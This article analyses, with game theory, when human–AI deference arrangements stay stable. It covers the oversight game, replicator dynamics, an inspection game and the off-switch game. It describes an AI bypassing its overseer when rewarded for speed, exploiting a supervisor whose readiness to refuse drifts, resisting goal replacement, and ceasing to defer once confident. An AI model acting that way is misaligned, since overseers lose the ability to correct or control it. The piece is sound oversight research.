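# When human deference arrangements with AI are stable: attractors, basins of attraction and disturbances under learning

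## What is a deference equilibrium, and why ask whether it is stable?

A deference equilibrium is a pair of matching habits, one in an AI system and one in the person who supervises it. The AI system stops and asks for permission before a risky action, and the person examines the proposed action before it goes ahead. The pair is an equilibrium if neither side would do better by dropping its habit while the other kept to its own. The everyday case is an approval request from an AI agent, which carries out tasks in many steps with tools such as email or payment services. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an overview of safety methods, gives the example of an agent that asks its user before finalising an expensive purchase.

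Neither habit is certain to last. Training changes how often an AI system asks, and a supervisor who has approved two hundred harmless requests in a row may read the next one less carefully, or not at all. Each change affects what the other side gains from its habit, because asking achieves nothing if nobody reads the requests, and a supervisor has nothing to read if the system doesn't ask. Whether the arrangement lasts therefore depends on what follows a small departure from it. The two sides may return to asking and checking, or a lapse on one side may give the other a reason to lapse too.

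### Corrigibility

The AI system's half of the arrangement is a form of corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its overseers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports that they are broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. Recent usage is a little wider. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also counts a system as corrigible if, more generally, it helps to keep developers or users informed and in control.

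Soares and colleagues saw a problem here because an agent can have an incentive to stop people from changing its goal. Suppose an agent always chooses whatever best fulfils some goal U. If its programmers replace U with a different goal, the world will usually end up worse as measured by U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the replacement. It has this reason even if it knows that the programmers wrote U down by mistake.

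Corrigibility and a deference equilibrium can each exist without the other. A perfectly corrigible AI system offers little protection if its supervisor approves everything unread. Conversely, an AI system may ask only because asking currently benefits it. That falls well short of the system Soares and colleagues hoped for, which would never have an incentive to resist. They thought it unwise to build one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Stability is a pressing question mainly for systems that ask only while it benefits them.

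### A one-state oversight game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this dependence explicitly. It extends the off-switch game, a one-shot model of an agent that can let a human switch it off, to a long run of decisions. At every step the AI chooses *ask* or *play* (act without asking), and at the same moment the human chooses *oversee* or *trust*. The moves are simultaneous because a person cannot attend to every decision as it arises, and so has in effect decided beforehand whether to look. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down. Otherwise the proposed action goes through, even when the AI asks but the human trusts, or the human oversees but the AI plays.

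For questions of stability it is enough to study a single risky decision that comes up again and again. Let L be the expected loss if the AI's proposed action goes ahead unchecked, c_a the cost of asking and c_h the cost of checking. Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward, which subtracts a penalty for an unsafe action, a cost for each request and a cost for each check. One number per cell therefore suffices:

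| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −L | −L − c_h |
| **AI asks** | −L − c_a | −c_a − c_h |

In one of Overman and Bayati's test cases, a user tells an AI assistant to open a smart lock for everyone who was emailed an invitation to a party. If the assistant misreads the emails, it could let strangers into the house. Overman and Bayati put the probability of harm at this step at 0.80 and the penalty at 40, and they deduct 3 for asking and 3 for checking. If we ignore what the assistant does afterwards, L is 0.80 × 40 = 32. The payoffs are then −32 for play/trust, −35 for each of the two mismatched cells, and −6 for ask/oversee.

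In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) likens it to a "self-fulfilling agreement", since no player gains by breaking it alone. At ask/oversee, the payoff is −c_a − c_h. If the AI alone switches to play, the payoff becomes −L − c_h, which is lower when L exceeds c_a. If the human alone switches to trust, it becomes −L − c_a, which is lower when L exceeds c_h. So when L exceeds both c_a and c_h, ask/oversee is a strict equilibrium, meaning that either player would do worse by switching alone.

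Play/trust is also a strict equilibrium, however large L is. If only the AI switches, asking adds c_a and prevents nothing, because the human is not checking. If only the human switches, checking adds c_h and prevents nothing, because the AI does not wait for an answer. Neither mismatched cell is an equilibrium, since either player would gain by switching alone. In the smart-lock case, the two parties can stay at −32 even though −6 is possible, because they can only reach it if both switch. Ask/oversee is the deference equilibrium of this game, and play/trust is its unsupervised equilibrium.

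Deference is the better of the two only if L exceeds the sum of the costs, but it can be stable even when it is worse. With L at 5 and both costs at 3, asking and checking is still a strict equilibrium, although its payoff is −6 and the payoff from leaving each other alone is −5.

The unsupervised equilibrium depends on the rule that the human cannot intervene without a request. Overman and Bayati adopted this rule to represent highly autonomous systems in which forced intervention costs too much or is infeasible. If a check alone could stop the action, a human at play/trust would gain L − c_h by starting to check, and the unsupervised equilibrium would disappear. The deference equilibrium depends on the shared loss. If the AI's reward left out L, or counted it at less than c_a, the AI would always do better to play, and there would be no deference equilibrium. Sharing the costs makes no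 difference, because neither player controls the other's cost, so each would face the same comparison if the AI bore only c_a and the human only c_h.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under a shared reward and wherever safe policies exist, some safe pair of policies is an equilibrium among the safe ones. The theorem does not show whether learners reach that equilibrium or stay there. In the one-state game, an unsafe equilibrium also exists at exactly the same values of L and the costs as the safe one. Dable-Heath and colleagues remark that the practical meaning of a game with several equilibria will probably depend on where the system starts and whether it can learn.

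### The square of habits

To track how the players' behavior changes as they learn, let x be the probability that the AI asks and y the probability that the human checks. Each state of the relationship is then a point in a square, with x running from left to right and y from bottom to top. The deference equilibrium is at the top right corner, (1, 1), and the unsupervised equilibrium is at the bottom left, (0, 0).

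Given the payoffs in the table, the AI gains Ly − c_a by asking rather than playing, and the human gains Lx − c_h by checking rather than trusting. So the AI does better by asking when the human checks with a probability above c_a/L, and the human does better by checking when the AI asks with a probability above c_h/L. In the smart-lock case, both thresholds are 3/32, or about 9%.

What the players do with these gains depends on their learning dynamics, the rule by which they change their behaviour in response to results. Under policy gradient, a common way to train AI systems, the learner raises the probability of actions that earned more than expected. People may simply imitate whatever seems to pay for their colleagues. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey a family of such rules, among them the replicator equation, under which a behaviour grows in proportion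 to its payoff advantage over the current average. For the oversight game it reads:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(Ly − c_a)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(Lx − c_h)

The last bracket in each line is the gain calculated above, and its sign determines the direction of change. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) slow the change near the edges of the square, where a player rarely tries one of the two behaviours and so has little experience of it to learn from.

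The lines x = c_h/L and y = c_a/L divide the square into four regions. In the upper-right region, asking and checking are both worthwhile, and the point moves towards (1, 1). Neither is worthwhile in the lower-left region, so the point moves towards (0, 0). The other two regions are less simple. If, for example, the AI nearly always asks and the human hardly ever checks, the AI will ask less and less because its requests achieve almost nothing, while the human will check more and more because checking could prevent a great deal of harm. The outcome depends on which of them changes faster.

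Some vocabulary from the study of dynamical systems makes this picture exact:

- A *fixed point* is a state at which learning produces no further change. Under the replicator equation the square has five: the four corners, and the crossing of the two lines, where both players are indifferent.
- A fixed point is *stable* if learners who start close enough to it stay close. A coin on a level table is stable in this sense: push it an inch and it stays an inch away.
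- It is *asymptotically stable*, or an *attractor*, if those learners also return to it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl.
- The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of all starting points from which learning leads to it.
- A *separatrix* is the boundary between two basins.

In the oversight game, the separatrix passes through the crossing point and slopes down from left to right. Learning leads to deference from any state above and to the right of it, and to the unsupervised corner from any state below and to the left. Its exact shape depends on the learning rule. The crossing point is a Nash equilibrium, because both players are indifferent there and gain nothing by moving. But if both probabilities shift slightly in the same direction, learning moves the players away from it, to deference if the probabilities rose and to the unsupervised corner if they fell.

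Because of the separatrix, the size of a disturbance matters more than how long its cause lasts. Suppose a week of overwork makes a supervisor careless. If the pair is still on the deference side of the separatrix when the week ends, ordinary learning restores deference. But if the pair has crossed it, deference does not return when the overwork ends, because by then asking and checking each bring too little benefit to recover.

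### Who is learning?

Dable-Heath and colleagues asked in 2025 whether AI agents that keep learning without proper constraints could "learn their way" out of the region where they defer. Their model has two AI agents, each of which can act or ask a human for guidance, and a human who follows a fixed strategy. They call a game corrigible only when it has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both agents ask. The one-state oversight game would fail an equivalent test, because play/trust is a second equilibrium. They conjectured that agents that learn a human's preferences would eventually stop asking, but left the question for future work. Developers could prevent this by freezing the agents' parameters, but Dable-Heath and colleagues point out that much of a learning system's value comes from adapting to the setting where it is used.

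In their model only the AI agents could learn, but outside it x and y can change for other reasons. If a developer freezes an AI system's policy on release, x stays at its trained value and only the human adapts. When that value is near 1, checking yields a net benefit of almost L − c_h per decision, so the habit of checking should grow. If it is below c_h/L, even a diligent supervisor will find that checking takes more effort than it is worth.

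The human's habits also change through learning. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring of a partner's actions. This definition applies to both people and machines because it doesn't require access to anyone's inner state. In the paper's simulations of social dilemmas, a strategy that monitors a partner until good conduct reaches a threshold, and only occasionally after that, does well in a wide range of interactions. In the square, growing trust is a fall in y. Checking less saves effort and is often sensible, so the fall is hard to guard against. The paper also points to the danger of AI systems that appear aligned during training and pursue other goals once close monitoring has ended.

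Developers learn too, from sales and penalties, and they choose which AI system to release next. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, alongside developers who supply either safe systems at extra cost or unsafe ones at the risk of a penalty. Successful strategies spread in both populations. A user who checks and then stops using an unsafe product pays its developer only once, whereas a user who never checks keeps paying every round, which leaves the penalty as the only deterrent. The model settles into one of three regimes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems in wide use, or safe systems in wide use. Safe systems come into wide use when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

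These results come from a model in which developers choose between safe and unsafe products, not between AI systems that ask and AI systems that play. Still, similar commercial pressure affects how often AI systems ask. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that as agents become more capable and reliable, users might prefer, safety concerns aside, to give them more autonomy and interact with them less. A developer who follows that preference can release a successor that asks half as often. The value of x then changes overnight, rather than in the small steps that training or experience would have produced, while the supervisor still has the habits formed on the old model.

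## Which deference equilibria draw nearby learners back?

A new release that asks half as often moves the pair far from the corner it occupied. Small departures are easier to analyse, because the two replicator equations can be solved separately near a corner.

### Return speeds near the corners

Let u = 1 − x be the share of risky decisions on which the AI fails to ask, and v = 1 − y the share on which the human fails to check. Near ask/oversee both are small, so Lx and Ly are almost equal to L, and the replicator equations reduce to:

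du/dt = −(L − c_a)u

dv/dt = −(L − c_h)v

Each kind of lapse dies away exponentially, at a rate equal to what a lapse costs the player who commits it. This step is linearisation, and the two coefficients are the eigenvalues of the corner. A negative eigenvalue means that small departures shrink, and a positive one means that they grow. The same calculation at all four corners, with the smart-lock figures (L = 32, both costs 3), gives:

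| Corner | Rate for the AI's habit | Rate for the human's habit | Smart-lock case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask/oversee (1, 1) | −(L − c_a) | −(L − c_h) | −29, −29 |
| Play/trust (0, 0) | −c_a | −c_h | −3, −3 |
| Ask/trust (1, 0) | c_a | L − c_h | 3, 29 |
| Play/oversee (0, 1) | L − c_a | c_h | 29, 3 |

So deference and its absence both draw nearby learners back. In the smart-lock case, small lapses from deference fade nearly ten times as fast as small experiments with asking or checking at the unsupervised corner. The unit of time is arbitrary because it depends on how fast the players learn. If the AI learns faster than the human, every rate in its column grows by the same factor, but no sign changes.

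The loss L appears in the rates at ask/oversee but not in those at play/trust. Higher stakes therefore speed up the return to deference, but they don't change how quickly pairs very close to the unsupervised corner return to it. When both costs equal c, deference recovers faster than play/trust if L exceeds 2c, which is also the condition for deference to give the higher payoff. With L at 5 and costs of 3, the rate is 2 at ask/oversee and 3 at play/trust, so the unsupervised corner recovers faster. As L falls towards c_a, which can happen when an AI system learns what its user wants, the return to deference slows, and it stops at L = c_a.

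Learning moves the players away from the crossing point, which has one positive and one negative eigenvalue (about 2.7 and −2.7 in the smart-lock case). *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) shows more generally that an isolated equilibrium inside the square never attracts when each population's payoffs depend only on what the other population does. It is either a saddle, as here, or a centre, which nearby paths circle.

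A convergence guarantee does not determine which corner the players reach. Overman and Bayati rely on a known result that players who share a reward converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain more than a small amount by switching, if each independently improves its own results by policy gradient. Both corners are such equilibria. In their gridworld simulation, the players reached the better one. The AI's fixed base policy led through lava, and a human who intervened picked at random among the moves that avoided it. The AI learned to ask near the lava and the human learned to oversee there, while both settled on play and trust where there was no danger. The simulation is evidence that learners can reach deference, but not that they return to it after a push.

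### Evolutionary stability with distinct roles

One test for this kind of robustness comes from biology. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) defined the evolutionarily stable strategy, building on a paper Maynard Smith had written with George Price the year before. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a small group of mutants with any other strategy does worse than the residents. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) splits this into two conditions. First, no alternative earns more against the resident strategy than the resident strategy earns against itself. Second, if an alternative earns the same against the resident strategy, the resident strategy must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

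The second condition allows a mixed strategy to be stable. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource worth 2 points, and an injury subtracts 4. Two hawks fight and average −1 each, a hawk gets 2 against a dove and leaves it with 0, and two doves average 1 each. If every animal plays hawk half the time, hawk and dove both average 0.5, so a mutant that always plays hawk does as well against the residents as they do against each other. But against another mutant it averages −1, while a resident averages −0.5 against a mutant, so the mutants cannot spread.

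That second defence is unavailable when players have distinct roles. *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988, reprinted from 1980) showed that evolutionarily stable strategies must be pure if two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (Geritz, 2011) prove the sharper result that, in games with two roles, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

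The proof carries over to an AI system and its overseer. Each individual has a conditional strategy, which specifies what to do in the AI's role and what to do in the human's. If checking and trusting earn the human the same, given how residents behave in the AI's role, then a mutant that differs from residents only in the human's role earns as much against residents as they do. It can be kept out only if it earns less than residents do against other mutants. But a mutant in the AI's role behaves exactly as a resident would, so mutants and residents also earn the same against mutants. A strategy that permits such a tie is therefore not evolutionarily stable.

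The two strict corners of the oversight game therefore pass the test, and the crossing point fails it. But a strict equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. In the Hawk-Dove game with owners and intruders, "owners fight and intruders give way" is strict when the harm from injury exceeds the value of the resource, but so is the reverse rule, under which intruders fight and owners give way. The reverse rule is rarer in nature but equally stable. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider that follows it. An owner whose refuge is invaded darts off and enters another web, whose owner then darts off in turn.

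Conditional strategies assume that a supervisor could play the AI's role, which never happens. Two-population replicator dynamics don't need this assumption and lead to the same answer. Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, described it as already known that "virtually only" strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under a class of continuous-time selection dynamics. The theorem in Ritzberger and Weibull (1995) concerns whole faces of the strategy space, such as an edge of the square, and is useful below, where single points are not asymptotically stable.

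### Learners that keep a running score

"Follow the regularised leader" is a closer model of an AI system in training than a population of imitators. It is a family of learning rules under which a player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and favours the actions with the highest totals. A penalty term stops the player from committing to one action too early. One choice of penalty yields the replicator equation in continuous time. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in *Agentic Markets* that projected gradient ascent also belongs to the family.

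Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under any rule of this family. Earlier work had established the converse, that strict equilibria do attract. Their central argument shows up clearly in the oversight game if we replace the probabilities by their log-odds, X = ln(x/(1 − x)) and Y = ln(y/(1 − y)). The replicator equations then become:

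dX/dt = Ly − c_a

dY/dt = Lx − c_h

Neither X nor Y changes at a rate that depends on its own value, so a patch of starting points in the (X, Y) plane may stretch and bend as learning proceeds, but its area stays the same. No finite point can be an attractor, because the area of every nearby patch would have to shrink to zero. This argument doesn't rule out an attractor at a corner of the square, which is infinitely far away in log-odds. For example, X can double from 4 to 8 while the probability of asking rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%.

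Flokas and colleagues assume that learning happens in continuous time and that players see what every action would have earned. They also assume that at an equilibrium every unused action earns less than the ones in use, which holds in almost all games. Real training violates the first two assumptions. An AI system changes in discrete updates, and a supervisor who approves a request unread doesn't find out what reading it would have revealed.

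Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) drop both assumptions in *Survival of the strictest*. Their learners move in discrete steps, receive noisy estimates, and may observe only the payoff of the action they took. The equivalence still holds, but stability is now probabilistic. For any probability below one, learners who start close enough to a strict equilibrium will stay near it and converge to it with at least that probability. Convergence can't be guaranteed with certainty because one unlucky estimate can push them out of the neighbourhood for good.

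The guarantee holds only if systematic errors in the payoff estimates fade and the learning rate falls fast enough to limit the total effect of random errors, but slowly enough that learning never stalls. For learners who see only their own payoffs, a popular schedule makes the learning rate after n rounds roughly proportional to n^(−2/3) and reduces deliberate exploration as n^(−1/3). The guarantee does not cover a developer who uses a constant learning rate or a reward signal that persistently understates harm. If the understatement is large enough to push the perceived L below c_a, the deference equilibrium disappears.

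The condition on random error is harder to meet when harms are rare. The smart-lock step usually causes harm. A step that causes harm once in a thousand times, with a penalty of 32,000, has the same L of 32, but the standard deviation of a single unchecked outcome rises from 16 to about 1,011. A run of a thousand unchecked actions has a 37% chance of containing no harm, and a learner that has had such a run has experienced only the savings. Deference is still a strict equilibrium, but the neighbourhood in which Giannou and colleagues' result applies may be much smaller, or learning may be much slower.

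### When interests conflict

In the oversight game both players bear the loss. Suppose instead that the AI's reward makes it worthwhile to avoid the human, for example because it earns credit for finishing a task sooner. The standard model for such a conflict is an inspection game. Here the AI either asks or bypasses the human, and a check catches a bypass even though the AI made no request, as an audit of its logs might. An unchecked bypass gains the AI g and costs the human ℓ. If a check catches it, the AI loses d and the human loses nothing beyond c, the cost of checking. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first:

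| | Human does not check | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI bypasses** | g, −ℓ | −d, −c |
| **AI asks** | 0, 0 | 0, −c |

When g = 1, d = 4, c = 1 and ℓ = 10, no cell is an equilibrium. If the human always checks, the AI does better to ask, but then the human does better to stop checking. Once the human stops, the AI does better to bypass, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed. The AI is indifferent between asking and bypassing when the human checks with probability g/(g + d), or 20%, and the human is indifferent between checking and not checking when the AI bypasses with probability c/ℓ, or 10%. Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so if ℓ doubled to 20, the human would still check 20% of the time, but the AI would bypass only 5% of the time.

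The replicator equations are now:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(9 − 10x)

The last brackets differ from those of the oversight game, where more of either habit made the other more worthwhile. In the inspection game, checking encourages asking, but asking discourages checking. Bichler and colleagues name two kinds of game in which learning is known to converge: those with a common potential function and those in which each player's action raises the return to the other's. The inspection game is neither kind, unlike the oversight game, which is both. The eigenvalues at its mixed equilibrium are imaginary, about ±0.85i, so the equilibrium is a centre, and learners circle it without getting closer.

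The size of the cycle can be calculated exactly, because the product b(1 − b)⁹ · y(1 − y)⁴ stays constant along any path, where b = 1 − x is the rate of bypassing. Suppose a scandal has pushed checking up to 40% while bypassing stands at 10%. Bypassing is no longer worthwhile, so it falls to about 3%. Supervisors find little and check less, until they check only 7% of decisions. By then bypassing has begun to recover, and it peaks at about 21% before renewed checking brings it down. Both rates then return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats.

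Over a full cycle, checking averages exactly 20% and bypassing exactly 10%, and the average losses also match those at equilibrium. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) restates a similar classical result for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players use no-regret rules, which in the long run do about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, their average strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues warn that such averages guarantee nothing about day-to-day behaviour. In the example, unchecked bypasses average 8% of decisions but reach nearly 18% at the worst point of the cycle. The average is therefore the wrong measure for a harm that a company could survive at the average rate but not at the peak.

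The cycle is not an attractor either. Flokas and colleagues explain that, in the zero-sum case, a small push moves the players to a neighbouring orbit, where they stay. A single careless week would therefore change the size of every later swing.

When players learn in discrete steps, they can move away from the mixed equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues cite results showing this for discrete-time versions of these rules in zero-sum games, and others that establish chaos, in which tiny differences in starting point grow until prediction fails. In the inspection game, the players move outward because each update carries them a short distance along a tangent to their orbit, leaving them slightly outside it. If they update their log-odds with a learning rate of 0.1, one lap near the equilibrium takes about 74 updates and widens the orbit by roughly 30%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the orbit still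 widens by about 3% a lap. As it widens, the pair spends increasingly long stretches near the corners, where checking almost stops while bypassing is still rare, and then bypassing surges. Random feedback doesn't make the equilibrium stable either, since Giannou and colleagues prove that mixed equilibria fail their stability test at any learning rate.

Some changes to the model do stop the cycling. Song and colleagues find that mixed equilibria can attract nearby learners when payoffs also depend on what others in the same population do. This might apply to supervisors who share a queue. If a second check of the same request adds less than the first, checking becomes less worthwhile as colleagues do more of it, and in the inspection game that is enough to make behavior spiral in toward the equilibrium. A constant reward for unpredictability, which developers often add to policy-gradient training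 to keep a system exploring, has a similar effect, although it also shifts the point where behavior settles. In both cases, the AI still bypasses its overseer some of the time after behavior settles. If the payoffs leave a conflict of interest in place, learning may lead to steady partial deference, but it will not lead to the deference equilibrium of the oversight game.

### Drift

An equilibrium can also fail to be strict because the AI never makes the harmful proposals that the supervisor is there to refuse. Suppose a supervisor reads every request and would refuse a harmful one with probability z. The AI has the same payoffs as before, gaining 1 from a harmful proposal that she approves and losing 4 from one that she refuses. When z is above 20%, the AI expects to lose by making harmful proposals, so it makes none. A supervisor who would refuse harm then gets the same payoff as one who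 would approve anything. Every value of z from 20% to 100% therefore gives an equilibrium, and in all of them an observer would see only harmless requests being approved.

Binmore and Samuelson (1999) describe this pattern in general in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*. Learning models typically have resting states that are not isolated, because equilibria that differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise form connected sets. Small disturbances that the basic model leaves out, which they call drift, can be critical to whether such a set is stable. The failure is consistent with the theorem from predecessors of Flokas and colleagues that strict equilibria attract, since no point on the line is strict. It arises from the kind of tie that their assumptions exclude as exceptional, but that is common in games with a sequence of moves.

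Learning may not remove the habit of approving everything, even though that habit is never better than readiness to refuse and is sometimes worse. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominated. In his foreword to Weibull (1995), *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Binmore cautions that evolution need not eliminate weakly dominated strategies, because the pressure against them may be too weak while other pressures act. For example, suppose 1% of proposals are harmful at first, a refusal prevents a loss of 10, and z starts at 50%. The AI's harmful proposals soon die out because refusals make them unprofitable. By then z has risen only to about 52%, and it stops there because the supervisor no longer meets the harmful proposals that would have strengthened the readiness to refuse.

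After that, forces too small to matter anywhere else decide what happens. If the attention or training needed to stay ready lowers the supervisor's payoff by 0.05 per decision, z begins to fall. It takes about 87 units of time to go from 95% to the 20% threshold, nearly twelve times as long as a small cycle in the inspection game, and the record of approvals looks perfect throughout. The AI can gain from harmful proposals only once z is below the threshold. An opposing force, such as one created by occasional harmful requests, planted or genuine, could hold z up. Binmore and Samuelson give a sufficient condition for drift to create strongly stable states near such a set.

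Indifference is often harmless, however. If the AI can phrase a request in two ways that the human treats alike, no single mixture of phrasings is a strict equilibrium, and the choice between them may drift. The total probability of asking still obeys the original replicator equation, so the set of states in which the AI asks in either way and the human checks is attracting as a whole. Results about faces, such as Ritzberger and Weibull's, are useful for cases like this. *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends strictness from points to sets and characterises the resulting strict equilibrium sets with variants of the replicator dynamics. The supervisor's line of equilibria is not a strict equilibrium set, because she can move along it without lowering her payoff, past the 20% mark, to a state in which the AI gains by proposing harm.

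## Does learning what the human wants remove the reason to defer?

So far L, the expected loss from an unchecked action, has been a constant. In practice it depends partly on how well the AI system knows what its user wants. An assistant that has read someone's email for a year should misread fewer invitations than a new one, so its unchecked actions should do less harm. If learning keeps reducing L, the benefit of asking the user may eventually be too small to justify it.

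*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) isolates this effect in a model where a robot proposes an action worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her but is unsure of U. She knows U but cannot write down her preferences as complete instructions. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

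### What waiting is worth

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Without her, the robot has to rely on its average estimate. It acts if E[U] is positive and switches itself off otherwise, which yields max(E[U], 0). The value of waiting is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The gain comes entirely from the link between her decision and U, so if the robot were switched off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

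When E[U] is positive, the formula reduces to E[max(−U, 0)], the expected loss from the bad actions that she would have stopped. That is L in the oversight game, if we assume that the human shares the robot's estimate until she pays c_h to check. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Then L = σφ(1/σ) − (1 − Φ(1/σ)), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. As the robot learns, σ falls:

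| Standard deviation σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Value of waiting (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

The first halving of σ divides L by about 20, and the second divides it by about 2,400. Harmful actions become rarer, and the ones that remain do less harm.

The value of waiting also depends on the mean of the robot's belief. If the robot's best guess is that the action is worth zero, waiting is worth about 0.4σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.1, more than in the first row of the table. A well-informed AI system can therefore have good reason to ask about close calls long after it has stopped asking about everything else. But if the belief is normally distributed, waiting is never worth more than about 0.4σ, so for any fixed downside to asking, there is a σ below which asking isn't worthwhile.

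### How the equilibrium disappears

Suppose asking and checking each lower the payoff by c = 0.01, with the mean still at 1. At σ = 1, deference is a strict equilibrium. Asking is worthwhile if the other player checks at least 12% of the time, and checking is worthwhile if the other player asks at least that often. This threshold, c/L, rises as σ falls and reaches 100% at σ ≈ 0.58, where L equals 0.01. At that value of σ, the crossing point of the two lines in the square merges with the deference corner. At σ = 0.5, small lapses from asking and checking grow, and learning leads to play/trust from every state in which both players still try both behaviours.

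Even without a disturbance such as a careless week or a run of bad luck, ask/oversee can stop being an equilibrium while the players are exactly at it. Pushing them back to that corner would not help, because learning would take them away again.

The end of deference isn't necessarily a loss either. With these costs, deference stops being the better arrangement at σ ≈ 0.67, where L equals the sum of the costs, so it continues slightly longer than it is useful. The danger is an overconfident AI system. If its belief has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should be 1, the system stops asking even though each request would still be worth 0.083, and the human and the AI together forgo a net gain of 0.063 per decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

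### Humans who make mistakes

A human who sometimes vetoes good actions reduces the value of waiting further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model a human whose errors are most likely when little is at stake, and find that with a normal belief of mean μ, the value of waiting is

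σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As σ approaches zero, the first term does too, but the second does not if she ever overrules a correct guess. So a robot that is certain of U will wait only for a human who never makes mistakes, even if waiting itself has no drawback.

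Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal beliefs and the pattern of errors. In their general condition, the robot prefers acting to waiting when the expected gain lost to wrong vetoes exceeds the expected loss prevented by right ones:

P(U ≥ 0) · P(veto | U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0] > P(U < 0) · P(veto | U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]

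This separates two kinds of bad supervisor. A supervisor who approves everything makes both sides zero, so asking achieves nothing and any drawback to asking is enough to end it. One who vetoes at random does harm when most proposals are good.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. In the example with mean 1 and free requests, the robot stops waiting for her decision when this error rate exceeds 7.1% at σ = 1, 0.42% at σ = 0.5, and about one in 560,000 at σ = 0.25. The better the robot knows what she wants, the more reliable she has to be for her veto to be worth having, and no human supervisor could meet the σ = 0.25 threshold. An error rate of 1% has nearly the same effect as a cost of 0.01 per request.

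### Two AI agents and one human

Dable-Heath and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their two-agent game, in which the human picks the better of two moves with a fixed probability. In their simplest case, two industrial robots share the human's payoff but are unsure which of them should process which resource. Dable-Heath and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium for each combination of the robots' beliefs about the game and about the human's reliability. Over a range of these beliefs, both robots ask the human. In this case, where the robots cannot interfere with each other, a more reliable human makes asking more attractive.

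That pattern does not hold when the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict. The alternative to asking is now a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which each agent's best move depends on the other's. Both agents still ask in one region of the map, but elsewhere an agent asks *more* as the human becomes less reliable. When the agents are nearly certain that there is no conflict, they act as they would if they could not ask. When they are sure of a conflict, both still ask some of the time.

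Dable-Heath and colleagues also study an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker and may consult a human who has seen the attacker's move. The defender consults a fully rational human whenever it is at all uncertain about the relevant payoffs, but it never strictly prefers to consult one who chooses at random. The amount of human unreliability the defender will tolerate grows almost linearly with its uncertainty, averaged over all pairs of symmetric two-move games.

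All these results are equilibria at fixed beliefs. The conjecture that learning agents would eventually stop asking rests on a sketch in an appendix. In that sketch, each agent updates by Bayes' rule after a noisy observation of the human, and Dable-Heath and colleagues expect both to converge on a shared-payoff game that matches her true preferences. They write that, for a human who is not perfectly rational, they observed the loss of deference as the players became certain of the game. However, they had computed a series of equilibria at increasingly certain beliefs and had not run a learning process that passed through them. The loss of deference near certainty is therefore a result for some of their games, but it remains a conjecture that learning agents will reach that certainty. Whether agents would stop asking also depends on which game is the true one, since on their map some asking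 remains even when the players are certain of a conflict.

### Fully updated deference

An article on the website Arbital named the general objection "the problem of fully updated deference". An AI system of this kind defers because the human's answer is evidence about what is best. Once it has learned from all the evidence she can provide, her veto gives it no new information, and it will do whatever it thinks best.

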